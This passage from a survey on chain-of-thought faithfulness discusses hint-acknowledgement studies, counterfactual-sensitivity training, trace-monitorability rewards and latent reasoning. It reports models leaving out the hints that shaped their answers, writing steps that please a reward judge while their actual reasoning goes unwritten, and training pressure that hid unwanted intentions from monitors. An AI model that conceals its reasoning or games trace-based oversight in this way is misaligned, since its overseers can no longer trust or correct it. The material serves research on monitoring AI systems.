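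Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to users. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, finds that only the trace acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases.

### Training the answer to depend on the steps

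Another way to test faithfulness is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. They found that the effect on the answer varied widely across tasks.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, turned the test into a training method, known as causal consistency regularization or Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR). The model writes a trace $T$ for a question $X$. A small editing model then makes a damaging change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, to produce $T'$. If a checker confirms that the original was valid and the edited version is not, training uses the loss

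$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(Y \mid T, X)\,\|\,p(Y \mid T', X)\big)$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second lowers the loss when the edit changes the probabilities of the possible answers $Y$.

In attempt A, the editor might change 18 × 2 to 18 + 2. Suppose the model gives 36 a probability of 0.9 and 20 a probability of 0.1 before the edit, and the reverse afterwards. The divergence is 1.76, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the loss falls by 0.88. If the edit doesn't change the model's probabilities, the divergence is zero and the loss does not fall.

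Akter and colleagues measured how often such edits changed an answer that had been right. These are their results for Llama-2-13B, an old open model, on GSM8K:

| Training | Right answers (%) | Answer changes after edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 22.4 |
| Process supervision | 82.1 | 45.7 |
| Process reward model | 81.7 | 52.3 |
| CSR | 80.5 | 85.1 |

Step-level supervision doubled how much the answer depended on the trace, although this was not a goal of the training. This is some of the most direct evidence that such supervision can affect faithfulness. CSR increased the dependence much more but reduced accuracy slightly. It also had an effect on kinds of edit that were not in its training, where 64% to 76% of answers changed. Rewording a trace without changing its meaning altered the answer less often than before, so CSR didn't simply make the model unstable.

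But the test can be misleading. In the paper's example, a corrupted line reads "20 + 8 = 12". Ordinary models keep the answer 12, while the CSR model answers 28, which Akter and colleagues take as proof that it depends on the trace. As printed, though, the line still ends in 12, so a model that copied its answer from the trace would also say 12. The measure also counts any change as a success, even if the new answer doesn't follow from the altered step. A model that noticed the planted error and silently corrected it would fail, although users would usually want this.

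Even a perfect CSR score would leave out part of what faithfulness means. Suppose a model settles on 36 because of the brother's remark, writes attempt A to fit that answer, and then takes its final answer from the trace. Editing the trace will change the answer, so this would count as success under CSR, but the hint test would detect that the trace omits the remark. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) makes a related distinction between a trace that is sufficient to support an answer and one that was necessary to reach it.

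### Rewarding traces that people read as evidence

If a reward depends only on the answer, the model gains nothing by making its trace look careful or harmless. Adding a reward for good-looking steps gives it a reason to write steps that please the judge. When those steps differ from the reasoning that finds the answer, the policy can earn both rewards by writing the steps the judge prefers and leaving the other reasoning unwritten. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, observe that pressure to look helpful and harmless limits how far readers can trust a text as evidence. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google in which training pressure on traces hid unwanted intentions.

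Developers have a practical reason to avoid this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces can reveal misbehaviour far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. A trace can be useful for monitoring even if it is not a complete account of the computation.

The harm probably depends on how strong the pressure is. OpenAI accidentally graded traces while training some of its models and concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitoring. An outside reviewer judged in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the evidence removed 80% of the added concern about those models.

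Supporters of step-level rewards can reply that checking a claim is different from judging its style. In the chess experiments, a stated win rate earned credit for matching the engine's, regardless of wording, and the model's moves came to depend more on the stated numbers. This reply is convincing for claims that a program can check. It is weaker for FaithMed, where a language model decides whether a trace shows suitable caution or a change of mind, and for DeepSeek's self-assessed proofs, where the model earns reward for admitting a flaw only if the verifier can find that flaw. Even a true claim may not have influenced the answer.

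Trainers can also reward checkable claims in the answer without rewarding the content of the trace. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, gave a correct statement 0.5 points, then added 0.5 if the cited documents supported it or subtracted 0.5 if they did not. They rewarded the reasoning part only for using the right tags. A combined score for correct answers, sound citations and justified refusals rose by an average of 11.5 points in reasoning models. For a user who mainly needs sources, this method provides much of what FaithMed offers with less training pressure on the trace.

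Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output. If a reader would give the actual output a probability of 0.25 without the trace and 0.9 with it, the trace supplies $\log_2(0.9/0.25) = 1.85$ bits of information. The method needs no labels of good or bad behaviour and no monitor that the model could learn to evade. It made traces more useful to monitors in three kinds of model whose traces earlier training had made less informative, and also in models without such damage.

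Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in their summary that traces and outputs became more consistent. Consistency helps predict what a model will do, but a justification invented after the model has reached its answer can also predict the output well.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Rewards for written steps can't directly shape the reasoning a model does without writing, and models are getting better at such reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that this ability tracks pretraining, and that models that predict ordinary text better, and so have lower perplexity, also solve more without a written trace. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase a model's control over what its traces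 show. The team calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects monitoring through traces to become harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking lower perplexity to better reasoning without a trace.

Supervising steps can strengthen reasoning that a model doesn't write out. In *DAIS*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on the intermediate questions and answers behind a decision, then asked them for the final answer directly. On questions about the EU's AI Act, average accuracy rose to 58.9%, compared with 53.3% for the best alternative. The paper explicitly does not claim that the intermediate answers are faithful explanations.

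A model that can reason without writing may still use what it writes. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more closely, regardless of how developers trained them after pretraining. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, but this measures whether models disclose what influenced them, not whether they follow their written steps.

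Some newer models carry out intermediate steps as lists of numbers inside the network and never turn them into words, so a PRM that reads text can't score those steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) adapts the hint test to these models. It compares how well different monitors can detect that a model relied on a hint when some of its reasoning is not in words.
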